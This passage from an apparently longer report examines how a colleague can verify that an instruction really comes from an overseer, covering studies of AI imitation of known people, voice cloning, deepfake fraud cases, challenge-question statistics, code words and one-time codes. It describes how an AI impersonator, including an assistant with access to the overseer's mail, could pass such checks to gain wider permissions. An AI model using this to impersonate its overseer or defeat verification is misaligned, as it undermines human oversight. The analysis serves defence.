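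## Do people who know the overseer notice an AI imitating them?

Mara's colleague may see no need for a challenge question because, after years of working with her, they know how she writes, what she jokes about and what she would never ask for. A message that gets all this right is easy to trust. Three studies have tested whether people can tell someone they know from an AI imitation. In all three, the AI system could draw on the person's private messages, so the results apply to an insider. An outsider with only public posts would have less material to imitate.

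### Three-minute chats

In the largest of these tests, *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people took part and AI systems imitated 12 individuals. Each participant chatted by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person, then judged which it was. Every chat had a set topic, ranging from those that needed little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, to those that needed a lot, such as a favourite trip. The AI's replies arrived at roughly the imitated person's typing speed, with random pauses, so that timing wouldn't give it away.

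The researchers built some imitations by prompting GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a sample of the person's chats, and others by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, on the person's own messages. Most versions could also look up "memories", summaries of the person's past conversations.

| Who was chatting | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sample chat and memories | 5.41% |
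| o1, sample chat and memories | 12.50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sample chat and memories | 25.00% |
| Llama, 500 training examples and memories | 25.43% |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples and memories | 35.14% |
| Llama, all training examples, no memories | 42.11% |
| Llama, all training examples and memories | 44.44% |
| The real person | 70.53% |

If this were an identity check, its false acceptance rate against the best system would be about 44%, and its false rejection rate about 29%. Suppose Mara's colleague thinks a message is equally likely to come from her or from an impersonator, and decides after a short chat that it is her. At these rates, the probability that it is Mara rises only from 50% to 61%.

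The participants had good reason to be suspicious. They knew what the study was about, and they learned after each chat whether it had been with the real person, which was true only about 28% of the time. This probably made them more likely to reject everyone, including their friends. Someone who gets an unexpected message at work is usually less wary, though a request for wider permissions should make them warier.

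The large models were mostly recognizable because they sounded too polished or too enthusiastic. Fine-tuning on messages fixed much of this, although the fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject abruptly. Fine-tuned on only 500 examples, the small Llama model did as well as Claude. Training cost less than $5, so an impersonator would mainly need to obtain the messages.

### What the memories added

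Adding memories to the best Llama model raised its pass rate from 42.11% to 44.44%. Each figure has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A simpler memory system scored 40.81%, slightly below the version with no memories.

Participants rated each partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). On topics that called for personal knowledge, memories raised the model's average rating from 3.50 to 4.17, but on other topics they lowered it from 3.48 to 3.19. Shi and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes forced a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong. Even the gain on personal topics is less than twice its standard error, although they describe the benefit of memory as clear.

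Access to private files could still help an impersonator pass a check, because the files might contain the required answer even if they add almost nothing to small talk. The participants were having a friendly conversation, in which a model can get by without knowing much, and weren't systematically asking for facts that only their friend would know.

### Questions about the outside world

The researchers asked participants to chat naturally but didn't stop them from trying to catch the AI out. Those who asked about current events, such as a recent Super Bowl half-time show, consistently succeeded. Asking where the other person was, or what it was like there, also worked. Asking "Are you AI?" failed because the models stayed in character, and most well-known tricks for confusing chatbots failed too.

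Shi and colleagues explained that the models had no access to events after their training or to live information about their surroundings, and thought this weakness would persist even if models got better at imitating style. Web search has since weakened that defence, because a model with a search tool can look up last night's half-time show or the weather in Mara's city while composing a reply. An insider might also learn Mara's location from her calendar.

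Questions about the overseer's surroundings can still work if nobody has written the answer down and the colleague asking already knows it. If the overseer and the colleague were both in the office that morning, the colleague might ask what was wrong with the lift. Asking what the overseer can see from her hotel window is less useful, because the colleague can't tell whether the answer is right.

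In two of the published chats, participants accepted doubtful answers that they couldn't check. In one, a Llama model without memories wrote that it had owned an expensive camera and photographed friends. The participant replied, "I had no idea you did that", and later told the researchers they didn't remember this person being into photography, but still judged the partner human, with a rating of 6 out of 7. In the other, a model with memories wrote that it had skipped an "insane" number of classes, then that it hadn't skipped any, and the participant gave it a 7.

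Both participants were being reasonable, since real friends contradict themselves and have pasts we haven't heard about. This makes an open question such as "What did you do at the weekend?" a poor identity check. Mara's colleague needs to ask a question to which they would recognise a wrong answer.

### The Personal Imitation Game

Participants in those chats had only one partner to judge. In the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues let people compare the real person directly with an imitation. An interrogator spends up to ten minutes in a chat room with the target, whom the interrogator knows, and another player pretending to be the target. All three discuss an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator has to pick the real target.

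Thirty people first played without any AI, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. The researchers then introduced a system, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, that imitated the paper's lead author. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, took part. The researchers didn't tell them about the AI until afterwards.

The last column of the table gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if the interrogators had simply tossed a coin.

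| Comparison | Result | 95% confidence interval | Probability by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person against a human mimic | Real person chosen in 17 of 30 rounds | 39% to 73% | 58% |
| AI against a friend, both imitating the author | AI chosen in 7 of 10 rounds | 40% to 89% | 34% |
| The author against the AI | Author chosen in 13 of 20 rounds | 43% to 82% | 26% |

None of these results is distinguishable from chance, but the samples are too small to show that the interrogators were guessing. The bottom row is compatible with friends being right anywhere from slightly less than half the time to four times in five. The middle row also doesn't show that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do.

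The study's design adds further doubt. The AI always played against a friend first and against the author later, so the participants had already read its messages before it faced him. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each one. And he had given the AI material that a thief with only his inbox would lack, including a 2,400-word autobiography, a personality test and a description of his writing style.

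In interviews, several friends thought the AI exaggerated the author's style, for instance by using the same greeting three times or too many emojis. One found it suspicious that the supposed author ignored an insult, because the real one would have pushed back. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

Interrogators' confidence was only a rough guide to whether they were right. In the games without AI, those who chose correctly were 86% confident on average, but those who chose wrongly were still 72% confident. Mara's colleague could therefore be fairly sure a message was from her and still be wrong.

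### The questions players couldn't ask

Wellyanto and colleagues banned questions about shared memories, such as one about a birthday present, to keep the game from becoming trivial, so players had to rely on style and personality. In the study without AI, anyone who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic forfeited that round's prize.

The rule implies that the researchers expected such a question to identify the mimic immediately. They had watched 59 people play earlier versions, so they were in a good position to judge. Their expectation is also very plausible when the mimic is human, because one friend often doesn't know what two others gave each other.

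Nobody tested the system on the birthday question, so the example doesn't show whether an AI with access to the messages could answer it. The system might have found a mention of the present in the author's archive of 434,085 messages from six platforms, since people often thank each other for presents in writing. Or it might have failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a real impersonator, since the researchers had removed other people's names and some sensitive conversations to protect privacy.

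The ban on questions about shared memories also limits what the other results can show. If interrogators picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds without such questions, they might have done much better with them, but how much better is unknown.

One participant who correctly picked the author explained that "he mentioned New Orleans, where we had our bachelor party". The AI had seen the same exchange but didn't join in. Both players' styles were plausible, and this single shared memory helped the participant identify his friend.

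But the author brought up the New Orleans trip himself, and nobody asked the AI about it. The AI had been instructed to stay on topic and not to invent biographical facts, which may be why it didn't mention the trip. The researchers found that it seldom used biographical details, even when the archive contained relevant ones. If asked directly, it might have searched for the trip and answered correctly.

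Another reason not to rely on memories that the claimant volunteers is that an impersonator can find the New Orleans trip in Mara's messages, mention it unprompted, and avoid everything it doesn't know. The colleague gets better evidence by choosing which memory to ask about.

### Friends and strangers

Not everyone who receives Mara's instructions knows her as well as this colleague does. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, measured how much familiarity matters, using ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They collected the volunteer's real replies to 60 prompts, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. For each prompt, judges saw the real reply mixed with replies from five AI systems and ranked all six by how likely each was to come from the volunteer.

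Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. They ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any system's, and significantly preferred it to the best system's. Five other judges were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer, and they ranked one system's replies significantly above the real ones.

A stranger can find an imitation of Mara more convincing than Mara herself. A help-desk worker who knows only her job title and employment history is much like those five judges, and shouldn't give any weight to whether she sounds right. The study is small, with one imitated person and a dozen judges. It may also have made the task easier for the friends by letting them compare the real reply with the fakes, whereas Mara's colleague would see only one message.

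In the study by Shi and colleagues, participants who often texted the imitated person were better at spotting the AI, as were those with more experience of AI. Closeness alone didn't significantly help, and even siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. A manager who talks to Mara every day but seldom reads her messages might therefore be easier to fool than a colleague who knows her less well but chats with her online.

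In the human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, the closest group of three got every round wrong, while the next two closest groups got every round right. With so few groups, this could easily be chance, but a reasonable explanation is that closeness can help either side, because close friends know what to look for when judging and what to copy when imitating.

Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped the model sound like the volunteer in everyday chat, while looking up old messages helped it match the volunteer's opinions. Systems that combined the two methods did best. An impersonator with enough of Mara's messages could do the same, so a colleague who asks for her opinion of a supplier, for example, may get the right opinion in the right tone.

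IMPersona, the Personal Imitation Game and the Individual Turing Test all used models from 2024, and the Individual Turing Test used a small one, Qwen2.5-7B. Later models may imitate people better, especially at using personal details without forcing them in, but none of the studies tested one. More capable models could also narrow the gap in IMPersona, where a perfect imitation would score only about 70% because participants recognised the real person 70.53% of the time.

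### Recognising a voice

If the colleague doubts a message, they might ask Mara to ring them. Her voice would reassure them, but software can now clone a voice from recordings.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test so far, in which 1,768 people judged whether recordings were real or fake. They identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar test in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Listeners seem to have become more suspicious of every voice, which would lead them to reject genuine overseers more often.

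Detection rates varied widely between the systems that made the fakes. Listeners caught only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are easy for an impersonator to use. The listeners could also replay each clip as often as they liked and learned after each one whether it was fake, while someone on the phone has to keep up a conversation. But a phone call also makes detection easier in some ways, because the caller has to keep talking and the listener can ask questions.

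The listeners in that test had no personal connection to the speakers. There is less evidence about familiar voices, and it is mixed. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and correctly recognised the clone only 37% of the time. However, students may not know a professor's voice nearly as well as a friend's. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tested only unfamiliar voices, but suggests that the speaker's partner or close friend might find the same clone less convincing.

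*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* provides some support for this. Researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Listeners found clones of a friend's voice less trustworthy than real recordings, or about the same, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. This resembles the pattern for written replies, but the listeners were giving their impressions of a voice and weren't trying to detect a fake.

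Someone who notices something slightly odd may still act. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers staged scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and a faked trusted number. The combination was highly persuasive, and the participants saw no immediate defence except agreeing on code words. Fourteen people are too few for a reliable success rate. Because a caller's number can be faked, a call that appears to come from Mara's number is weaker evidence that she is on the line than a call her colleague places to that number.

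### The Ferrari call

The best-known real success for a shared-memory question is still the 2024 Ferrari call, which ended when the executive asked the supposed Benedetto Vigna about a book recommendation. The question was good because the executive chose it on the spot and knew the answer.

By then the executive had several other reasons for doubt. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*, reports that the first WhatsApp messages, about a big acquisition, didn't come from Vigna's usual business number and had a different profile picture. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, they also urged him to sign a non-disclosure agreement immediately. On the phone, the caller said he was using an unfamiliar number because the matter was confidential, and wanted a currency-hedging transaction for a deal that might run into problems in China. Before asking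 about the book, the executive said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," according to BroBible's *Deepfake Scammers Fail To Infiltrate Ferrari After Exec Got Suspicious*.

The case shows that a shared-memory question can stop a live impersonation, and that a senior employee can politely put one to his boss, but not how often this works. Even if we treat it as a fair trial, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual confidence level. The sample is also biased, because a foiled fraud makes a good story, while a company that has lost money may prefer to keep quiet. We might also never hear of a case in which the impersonator knew the answer.

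The caller was also probably an outsider, since someone with access to Vigna's real WhatsApp account would have had little reason to write from an unfamiliar number. The case doesn't show that the question was essential, because the executive might have ended the call anyway or called Vigna back on his usual number.

Other impersonations have succeeded. In February 2026, Fideuram, the private-banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, transferred about €95 million after a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026) reports that the fraudsters also used AI to recreate the voice of a well-known business lawyer, and that €36 million was still missing in September. According to *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (Reuters, 2026), Fideuram's chairman believed the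 request was genuine and told the finance department to arrange the transfers.

This loss would be evidence against shared-memory questions only if someone had asked one and the impostor had answered it correctly. People have little reason to question a request they believe, so if Mara's colleague asks only when something seems wrong, the most convincing impersonators will never have to answer. The colleague would have to ask whenever someone wants wider permissions for an agent, even when the message sounds exactly like Mara.

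## How many questions, and of what kind, would a check need?

If Mara's colleague asks only one challenge question, an impersonator might guess the answer, or the real Mara might forget it. How much it helps to ask several depends on how much more often Mara can answer than an impersonator can, and on whether the impersonator's answers all come from one place. No experiment has measured these rates for a real overseer and a current model, so the rates below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

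### Requiring every answer

Suppose an impersonator answers each question correctly with probability *p* and the overseer with probability *r*, and that the answers are independent, so getting one right makes a claimant no more likely to get the next one right. If the verifier asks *n* questions and requires every answer to be correct, the impersonator passes with probability *pⁿ* and the overseer with probability *rⁿ*.

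Suppose an impersonator has a probability *p* = 0.85 of answering each question correctly, about the accuracy GPT-4 reached when it inferred Reddit users' attributes. Suppose a genuine overseer's probability is *r* = 0.9, which is generous given how often Google's users forgot their answers. A check that requires ten correct answers out of ten then admits about 20% of impersonators (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20) and only 35% of genuine overseers (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A longer check would stop more impersonators but also lock out more genuine overseers.

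The 2017 rules in NIST's *Enrollment & Identity Proofing* required at least four questions, all answered correctly, and allowed at most three attempts, though NIST has since banned the method for identity verification. At *r* = 0.9, Mara would pass on her first attempt 66% of the time, and within three attempts about 96% of the time if each attempt brought new questions. Retries also help the impersonator, whose chance at *p* = 0.85 rises from 52% to 89%. If the questions are hard enough that *p* is only 0.2, its chance over three attempts is about 0.5%, so the difficulty of the questions matters much more here than how many there are.

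### Allowing one mistake

A verifier can also forgive a wrong answer. Suppose the colleague asks five obscure questions, with *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.9, and accepts four right answers. The binomial formula gives the probability of at least *t* right answers out of *n*, when each is right with probability *q*:

P(at least *t* right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *qᵏ* × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *t* to *k* = *n*

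C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* questions the claimant gets right. For the impersonator, the probability of exactly four is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064, because any of the five questions could be the one it misses. The probability of all five is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so the probability of at least four is about 0.7%. The same sum for Mara is 92%.

| Right answers required, out of five | Overseer passes (*r* = 0.9) | Impersonator passes (*p* = 0.2) | Impersonator passes (*p* = 0.85) |
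|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% | 44% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.7% | 84% |
| 3 | 99% | 5.8% | 97% |

The 92% depends on Mara remembering obscure things very well. If *r* were 0.7, she would pass only 53% of the time. She might remember a vivid evening with the colleague well enough to justify the higher figure, but not a library card number.

Accepting some wrong answers is an old idea. In *Protecting Secret Keys with Personal Entropy*, Ellison, Hall and colleagues (1999) designed a scheme that locks an encryption key behind the answers to personal questions and lets the owner forget a few. In their worked example, the owner must answer 14 of 22 questions correctly. They estimated that a first name has about 8 bits of entropy, so 14 names would give 112 bits. They wanted an owner who used the scheme daily for 100 years to fail about once.

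That target relied on owners getting each answer right 95% of the time, a figure Ellison and colleagues said they assumed for lack of data. At 75%, close to what Google measured for its easiest questions, the owner would fail the check about 7.5% of the time. An impersonator that knew each answer with probability 0.85 would pass 99.7% of the time. The scheme is strong against a computer guessing names blindly, but its allowance for forgotten answers also helps anyone who has researched the owner.

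Ellison and colleagues worried about private investigators, so they suggested that people write cryptic prompts that would trigger a strong childhood memory without giving an investigator any clues. Most people who tried found good prompts very difficult to write, even with practice, and some couldn't do it.

In their design, nobody can tell whether an individual answer is right until enough of them are right together, which would help any verifier. Suppose two answers each have 256 equally likely values. An impersonator that learns only whether the pair is right may have to try all 65,536 combinations. If the verifier says which answer was wrong, the impersonator needs at most 256 attempts, because it can vary both answers at once and keep each one as soon as it is right. Mara's colleague should therefore say only that the check has failed. NIST's current guidelines similarly require services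 to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were accurate.

### When one source answers everything

All of these figures assume that the impersonator's answers are independent of each other, which is hard to defend when the impersonator is an AI with a search tool. If it can search Mara's mailbox, it can probably answer both the question about Lisbon and the one about the birthday present, but it may fail both without that access.

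Suppose there is a 10% chance that the impersonator holds an archive that answers every question, and that otherwise *p* is still 0.2. With four of five required, the false acceptance rate becomes:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.00672 ≈ 0.106

The rate has risen from 0.7% to 10.6%, and almost all of the new rate comes from the archive. Asking ten questions and requiring eight correct answers would lower it only to 10.01%. Adding more questions cannot bring it below 10% as long as the archive contains all the answers.

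A second round would therefore do little to distinguish Mara from an impersonator. If an impersonator has passed the first five questions, there is a 94% chance that it holds the archive, so it would also pass another five about 94% of the time. Mara would pass them 92% of the time, so passing the second round would be very slight evidence of an impersonator.

The Get Transcript breach, in which thieves had to enter a taxpayer's personal data before they reached the questions, shows how this can happen. *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) in the US, covers an early group of 224,688 attempts. The personal data was correct in 151,943 of them, and 124,870 of those (82%) then passed the questions.

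The second step therefore stopped fewer than one in five of the attempts that had passed the first. This gives a realistic pass rate for impostors who already hold part of someone's file, but it isn't a clean measurement of correlation, because thieves who failed the first step never reached the questions and some of the failures may have been system errors. According to TIGTA, the IRS had rated the service's authentication risk as low.

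### What a pass tells the verifier

The colleague doesn't really want to know how often impersonators pass. They want to know how likely it is that this claimant, who has just passed, is Mara. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds after a pass = odds before × (overseer's pass rate ÷ impersonator's pass rate)

With independent questions and four of five correct answers required, the overseer is about 137 times as likely to pass as the impersonator (0.919 ÷ 0.00672). Including the 10% chance of an archive lowers that ratio to about 8.7 (0.919 ÷ 0.106). The ratio then can't exceed 10, however many questions the colleague asks, because the overseer passes at most 100% of the time and the impersonator at least 10%.

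| Chance before the check that it is Mara | After a pass, no archive | After a pass, 10% chance of an archive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 49.0% |

The archive hardly matters for a routine message that is almost certainly genuine, but it matters a great deal for one that already looks wrong. In the bottom row, the colleague thinks at first that the request is probably fake, hears four or five right answers, and should still give it only about even odds of being genuine. Most people would feel far more reassured, I suspect because they picture a stranger guessing the answers.

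The colleague also has to guess the 10%. If the suspected impersonator is an assistant that Mara has given access to her mail, the figure should be much nearer 100%. At 50%, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.8.

### Two words drawn at random

Instead of five questions, Mara and her colleague could use two words picked with dice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, publishes a list of 7,776 words for this purpose, one for each possible sequence of five dice rolls. Two independent draws have 7,776², or about 60.5 million, equally likely results, which is about 25.85 bits. An impersonator who makes three different guesses has about a 5 in 100 million chance of being right.

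Names are much easier to guess. A study of human names quoted in Schneier on Security's *Secret Questions* (2010) found that an attacker with three guesses per question would get into at least one account in 84, unless the answer was a full name. That is about 240,000 times the chance of guessing the two words.

Two words are enough only because the verifier limits the guesses. EFF recommends six words, or 77 bits, for most uses, since an attacker who has copied an encrypted file can try passphrases on a computer without any limit on guesses. At a billion tries per second, that attacker would find a two-word passphrase in less than a tenth of a second. An impersonator gets only three guesses if the colleague hangs up after three wrong answers. EFF's word list also suits a phone call, because EFF removed words that are hard to spell and words that sound alike.

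The entropy comes from the dice. If Mara chooses a word herself, she is more likely to pick some of the 7,776 words than others. If one person in 50 with her background would choose "lighthouse", a first guess of "lighthouse" succeeds 2% of the time, and the word provides only 5.6 bits of protection against that guess. Her first word may also make her second easier to guess, as "lighthouse" suggests "keeper". An impersonator that knows about her sailing holidays can guess more accurately.

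She can have a little choice. If she rolls ten pairs and keeps the one she likes best, no pair becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so she loses at most 3.3 bits.

Random words also help against an impersonator who has the archive, provided that nobody has written them down. If the colleague requires the words as well as four of the five answers, and only one archive in a hundred contains the words, the false acceptance rate falls from 10.6% to about 0.1%. Another five questions about Mara's life could not achieve this, because the impersonator would find the answers in the same mailbox.

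### Questions wear out

Anyone listening to a check learns the answers given. The colleague might prepare 20 obscure questions and draw five at random for each check. An eavesdropper that has seen one check in which all five answers were right will know, on average, 1.25 of the next five answers. Its chance of getting at least four right rises from 0.7% to 7.3%. If it has seen two such checks with no question in common, the chance is about 32%.

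The colleague could retire every question after asking it, which keeps the rate at 0.7% but exhausts the list after four checks. Failed checks use up questions too, because the impersonator now knows what to research. In its 2017 rules, NIST advised against repeating questions in later attempts and banned questions that help someone answer later ones. "Who sat next to you at the dinner in Lisbon?" breaks that ban if the colleague then asks which city they visited after the project review.

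The same rules banned questions whose answers never change, such as a person's first car. They gave preference to questions about recent transactions between the applicant and the organisation doing the checking, for example the amount of a small deposit, and required at least 20 bits of entropy. Six random digits provide only 19.9 bits, so meeting the requirement takes seven.

### Questions written by a language model

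A supply of fresh questions about recent events would avoid much of this wear, and a language model can write them easily. Chan and Chan made this argument, the best one for keeping challenge questions, in January 2026. Their system writes questions from a user's records, such as recent purchases, and marks replies by meaning. It also uses a separate program to score how similar each reply is to a reference answer. A user who fails can try again with new questions.

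Judging answers by meaning could raise *r* considerably. Suppose Mara's rate rises from 0.9 to 0.98 because she no longer fails over wording. The colleague could then require five correct answers out of five, and Mara would still pass 90% of the time. An impersonator with *p* = 0.2 would pass 0.03% of the time, about one-twentieth of its rate under the rule that allows one mistake. Fresh questions would also defeat an eavesdropper that can only repeat old answers.

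Chan and Chan's experiment tested how well Llama 3.3 70B could mark answers. They prepared 1,000 questions with reference answers, then altered the answers so that some were still correct and others were wrong. The correct versions only added or removed inessential words, which makes them easier to judge than a half-remembered reply such as "the cinema near the harbour". Llama judged the answers in three runs, and the researchers averaged the results. Many of the sample questions they published are common security questions, such as a first pet or a mother's maiden name, but others ask about the last cinema visited or the most recent metro station.

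The 0.1% false acceptance rate in their results is the share of wrong answers that the system accepted, not the share of impersonators that would pass, because nobody in the experiment tried to impersonate anyone. If an impersonator knows 20% of the answers and the marker accepts one in a thousand of the impersonator's wrong answers, *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.2008. Marking errors this rare matter much less than what the impersonator knows, which the experiment didn't measure.

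An insider could know nearly all the answers, since the questions come from records. If Mara's assistant can read the same purchase history, it can look up each answer, and it could have a model write likely questions in advance. Suppose Mara, who has to rely on her memory, gets 80% of such questions right and the assistant gets 98%. If the check requires four correct answers out of five, she passes 74% of the time and the assistant passes 99.6% of the time, so a pass makes it more likely that the assistant is answering. An assistant that can make purchases for Mara might also know about some that she has never noticed.

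If answers are judged by meaning, they can also leak from the verifier's records. A service can store a password as a hash, a scrambled version that lets a program check for an exact match without keeping the password itself. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* notes that services often had to store the answers to security questions unhashed, because people recall them only approximately. A model that compares meanings also needs readable text, so anyone who gets into the records can read the answers.

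A model that writes and marks its own test may also misread the result. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) reports a small experiment with five AI systems. Some took knowledgeable answers as proof of identity, while others refused to set such a test or concluded that it couldn't prove who someone was.

The proposal would work better if its questions drew on records that Mara's assistants can't open, such as the office's door-entry log. Then an insider who can read her email would have to guess which entrance she used on Tuesday, unless she had mentioned it in a message. But many offices have only two or three entrances, and Mara probably uses the same one every day.

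## How can a secret agreed in advance be used without giving it away?

Two words picked with dice are very hard to guess, and they won't be in Mara's mailbox unless somebody wrote them down. But if she proves who she is by saying them, everyone who hears her learns them, and any software transcribing the call records them. Other ways of using a secret reveal less of it, and some reveal only whether two people have the same one.

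### The spoken code word

Most public advice recommends the simplest method, agreeing on a word and asking for it. The FBI's December 2024 warning, *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, lists this as its first tip, and the ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025) repeats it. Morgan's *The easy ways to outsmart scammers* includes secret family codes among the habits of experts at Which?, a British consumer group. Stay Safe Online's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* extends the idea to workplaces, where a team could use a word to confirm payments or requests for sensitive information.

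*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call to Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California. A man told her that a drug cartel had her daughter, then played what sounded like her daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She discovered the fraud when she called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. A code word could have ended the call much sooner, but only if Del Mastro had thought to ask for it while a stranger shouted at her, and had treated any excuse for not giving it as a failed check.

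Nobody appears to have measured how many people have a code word, remember it, or ask for it under pressure, and the organisations that recommend code words give no figures. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes Jennifer DeStefano, the target of a fake kidnapping, who asked a US Senate subcommittee how often anyone stops a distressed relative to check their identity and answered "more than likely, never".

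These missing figures matter more than the strength of the word. Suppose Mara's colleague asks for the word in six urgent calls out of ten, and Mara forgets it one time in five. Even a perfectly secret word would then stop only 60% of impersonators, and the colleague would wrongly turn Mara away in 12% of her genuine urgent calls.

### What the first use gives away

A fixed code word protects Mara only until she says it to the wrong person. NIST does not count passwords as resistant to replay because the user gives the same answer every time, and a code word has the same weakness. An impersonator could ring Mara, pose as her colleague and ask her for the word. It could then ring the colleague, pose as Mara and give the right answer.

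The person checking can also leak the word. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026) cites the head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, who told CBS News of cases in which the victim said the word before the caller did. The claimant should therefore always say it first. Mara's colleague shouldn't offer hints or correct a close guess, however upset the caller sounds.

A secret can leak before anyone uses it. When an editor at Scientific American suggested that her family agree on a private question and answer, a relative immediately typed the answer into a group text, so they had to choose another. If this happened in Mara's group, an assistant with access to any member's phone could find the answer. Stay Safe Online advises changing a secret word after anyone posts even a hint of it, and using different words for different groups.

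Forgetting is harder to fix because the obvious remedies can create new copies of the secret. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that he and his wife have a code word, and recommended that couples ask each other for it now and then. That works well in person, but rehearsing by phone or text exposes the word again. EFF points out that people in a panic forget basic things, and suggests writing the word down, since a scammer is unlikely to break into the house to find it. An AI assistant can't read a paper note either unless somebody photographs it, but it may be able to read a note on Mara's phone.

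EFF also suggests using an inside joke or a family meme as the word, which makes it easier to remember. That seems a good tradeoff against a stranger, but it is a poor one against an insider, because inside jokes come up often in group chats and two random words don't.

### Lists of single-use codes

If a secret can't be reused once it has been said aloud, Mara and her colleague can prepare several. They might print two copies of a list of 20 numbered codes. When a request arrives, the colleague asks for code 7, Mara reads it out, and both cross it off. Anyone who overhears it learns nothing about the other 19.

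NIST calls these look-up secrets. It requires that an approved random generator produce the codes, that each code have at least six digits, and that the verifier accept each one only once. The issuer must also deliver the list securely, for instance in person or by post. A service must store the codes as hashes, but the colleague can't do that with a sheet of paper, so anyone with a photograph of either copy could impersonate Mara until the list ran out.

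An impersonator can also trick Mara into reading out a code she hasn't yet used. If she and her colleague always take the next code on the list, the colleague will then ask for the code the impersonator has just obtained. It is better for the colleague to choose a number at random, because one stolen code out of 20 would then match the request only one time in 20. Mara should cross off every code she reads to anyone. If she and her colleague later find that their lists don't match, they know that somebody else has been asking for codes.

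### Codes from a clock

An authenticator app removes the need to print anything, because Mara's phone and the verifier's can compute the same one-time code from their shared key, *K*, and the time. In the usual version, each phone counts the 30-second intervals since the start of 1970. It then puts the key and the count through a keyed hash, a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can work back to the key, and cuts the result to six digits:

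*T* = ⌊seconds since the start of 1970 ÷ 30⌋

code = truncate(HMAC(*K*, *T*)) mod 1,000,000

HMAC is the keyed hash, and "mod 1,000,000" keeps the last six digits. At noon UTC on 5 December 2026, *T* was 59,882,400. Thirty seconds later it was 59,882,401, and the new value gave an unrelated code. An eavesdropper with a few old codes could test guesses at the key against them, but NIST requires a key with at least 112 bits of strength, so there are too many possible keys to try.

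NIST also requires the code to change at least every two minutes and the verifier to accept each code only once. Both sides compute the code from the same key, so both must protect it. An impersonator that copies the key from the colleague's phone can answer as Mara for as long as she and the colleague keep using that key.

Families can use the same apps. Eden (2026), in *Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code*, proposes that every member scan one QR code containing a shared key. The person checking asks for the first three digits of the current code, and the other person then asks for the last three (see *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes*). This gives both people proof. If one person only had to listen, a scammer in that role could say "yes, that's correct" to any number. A scammer still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing three digits, which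 Eden considers acceptable. An editor at Scientific American had already set up the same arrangement with his brother.

Eden acknowledges that whoever holds an unlocked or hacked phone can read out the right digits, so a correct code doesn't verify the person. If a whole family shares one key, a brother can also pass as his sister. This would be a serious flaw in Mara's team, because an assistant on any member's phone could answer in her name. Giving each pair of people its own key fixes this, but a team of ten would need 45 keys.

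### Ringing back

Calling back needs no shared secret. Mara's colleague hangs up and calls the number already on file, so a faked caller number doesn't help an impersonator. Stay Safe Online advises doing this even if the caller begs you to stay on the line. Calling back is also what finally exposed the fraud against Del Mastro.

The number on file must stay correct. Eden opens with a common scam message, in which a supposed child has broken their phone and asks a parent to save a new number. If the parent saves it, any later call to check that a message is genuine will go to the scammer. NIST treats a change of phone number as the enrolment of a new device, with the same precautions, and Mara's colleague should do the same. NIST also advises services to look for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card, before they send a code by phone, and it restricts the use of the ordinary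 telephone network for sending these codes.

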